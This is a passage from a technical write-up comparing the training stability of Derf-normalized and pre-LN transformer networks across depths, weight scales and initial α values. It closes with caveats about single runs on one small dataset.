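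Derf networks learned more slowly as depth increased, and beyond a certain depth they failed to converge. A smaller initial α raised that depth. Pre-LN networks with the same initial weights learned at about the same rate at every depth tested. In a second experiment with 12 blocks, Alekseev multiplied the initial MLP and attention weights by up to 4, except those for queries and keys, to avoid entropy collapse. Pre-LN networks remained stable at every multiple, while Derf networks with larger α failed at smaller multiples.

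Lower learning rates helped the Derf networks with large α considerably, and longer warm-up also helped. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, made little difference. A network that started with a very small α of 0.1 was stable but learned much more slowly over 90 passes. Keeping α fixed during training made convergence worse.

Gradient growth explains the direction of these effects better than their size. At 12 blocks, the measured growth in pre-LN matched Derf with α between about 0.9 and 1.3, depending on the blocks compared. Yet a Derf network with α = 0.8 learned more slowly than pre-LN, and the two learned at similar rates only when α was about 0.6. Changing the initial scale γ in the pre-LN network closed part of this gap, so some of it comes from how strongly the branches contribute at the start.

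These were single runs on one small dataset, and they provide little evidence about language models or fully trained networks. They are compatible with the good results of Chen and colleagues, because a transformer of ordinary depth that starts at α = 0.5 is well inside the stable region. Making such a network much deeper, or its initial weights much larger, without lowering α could move it out of that region.
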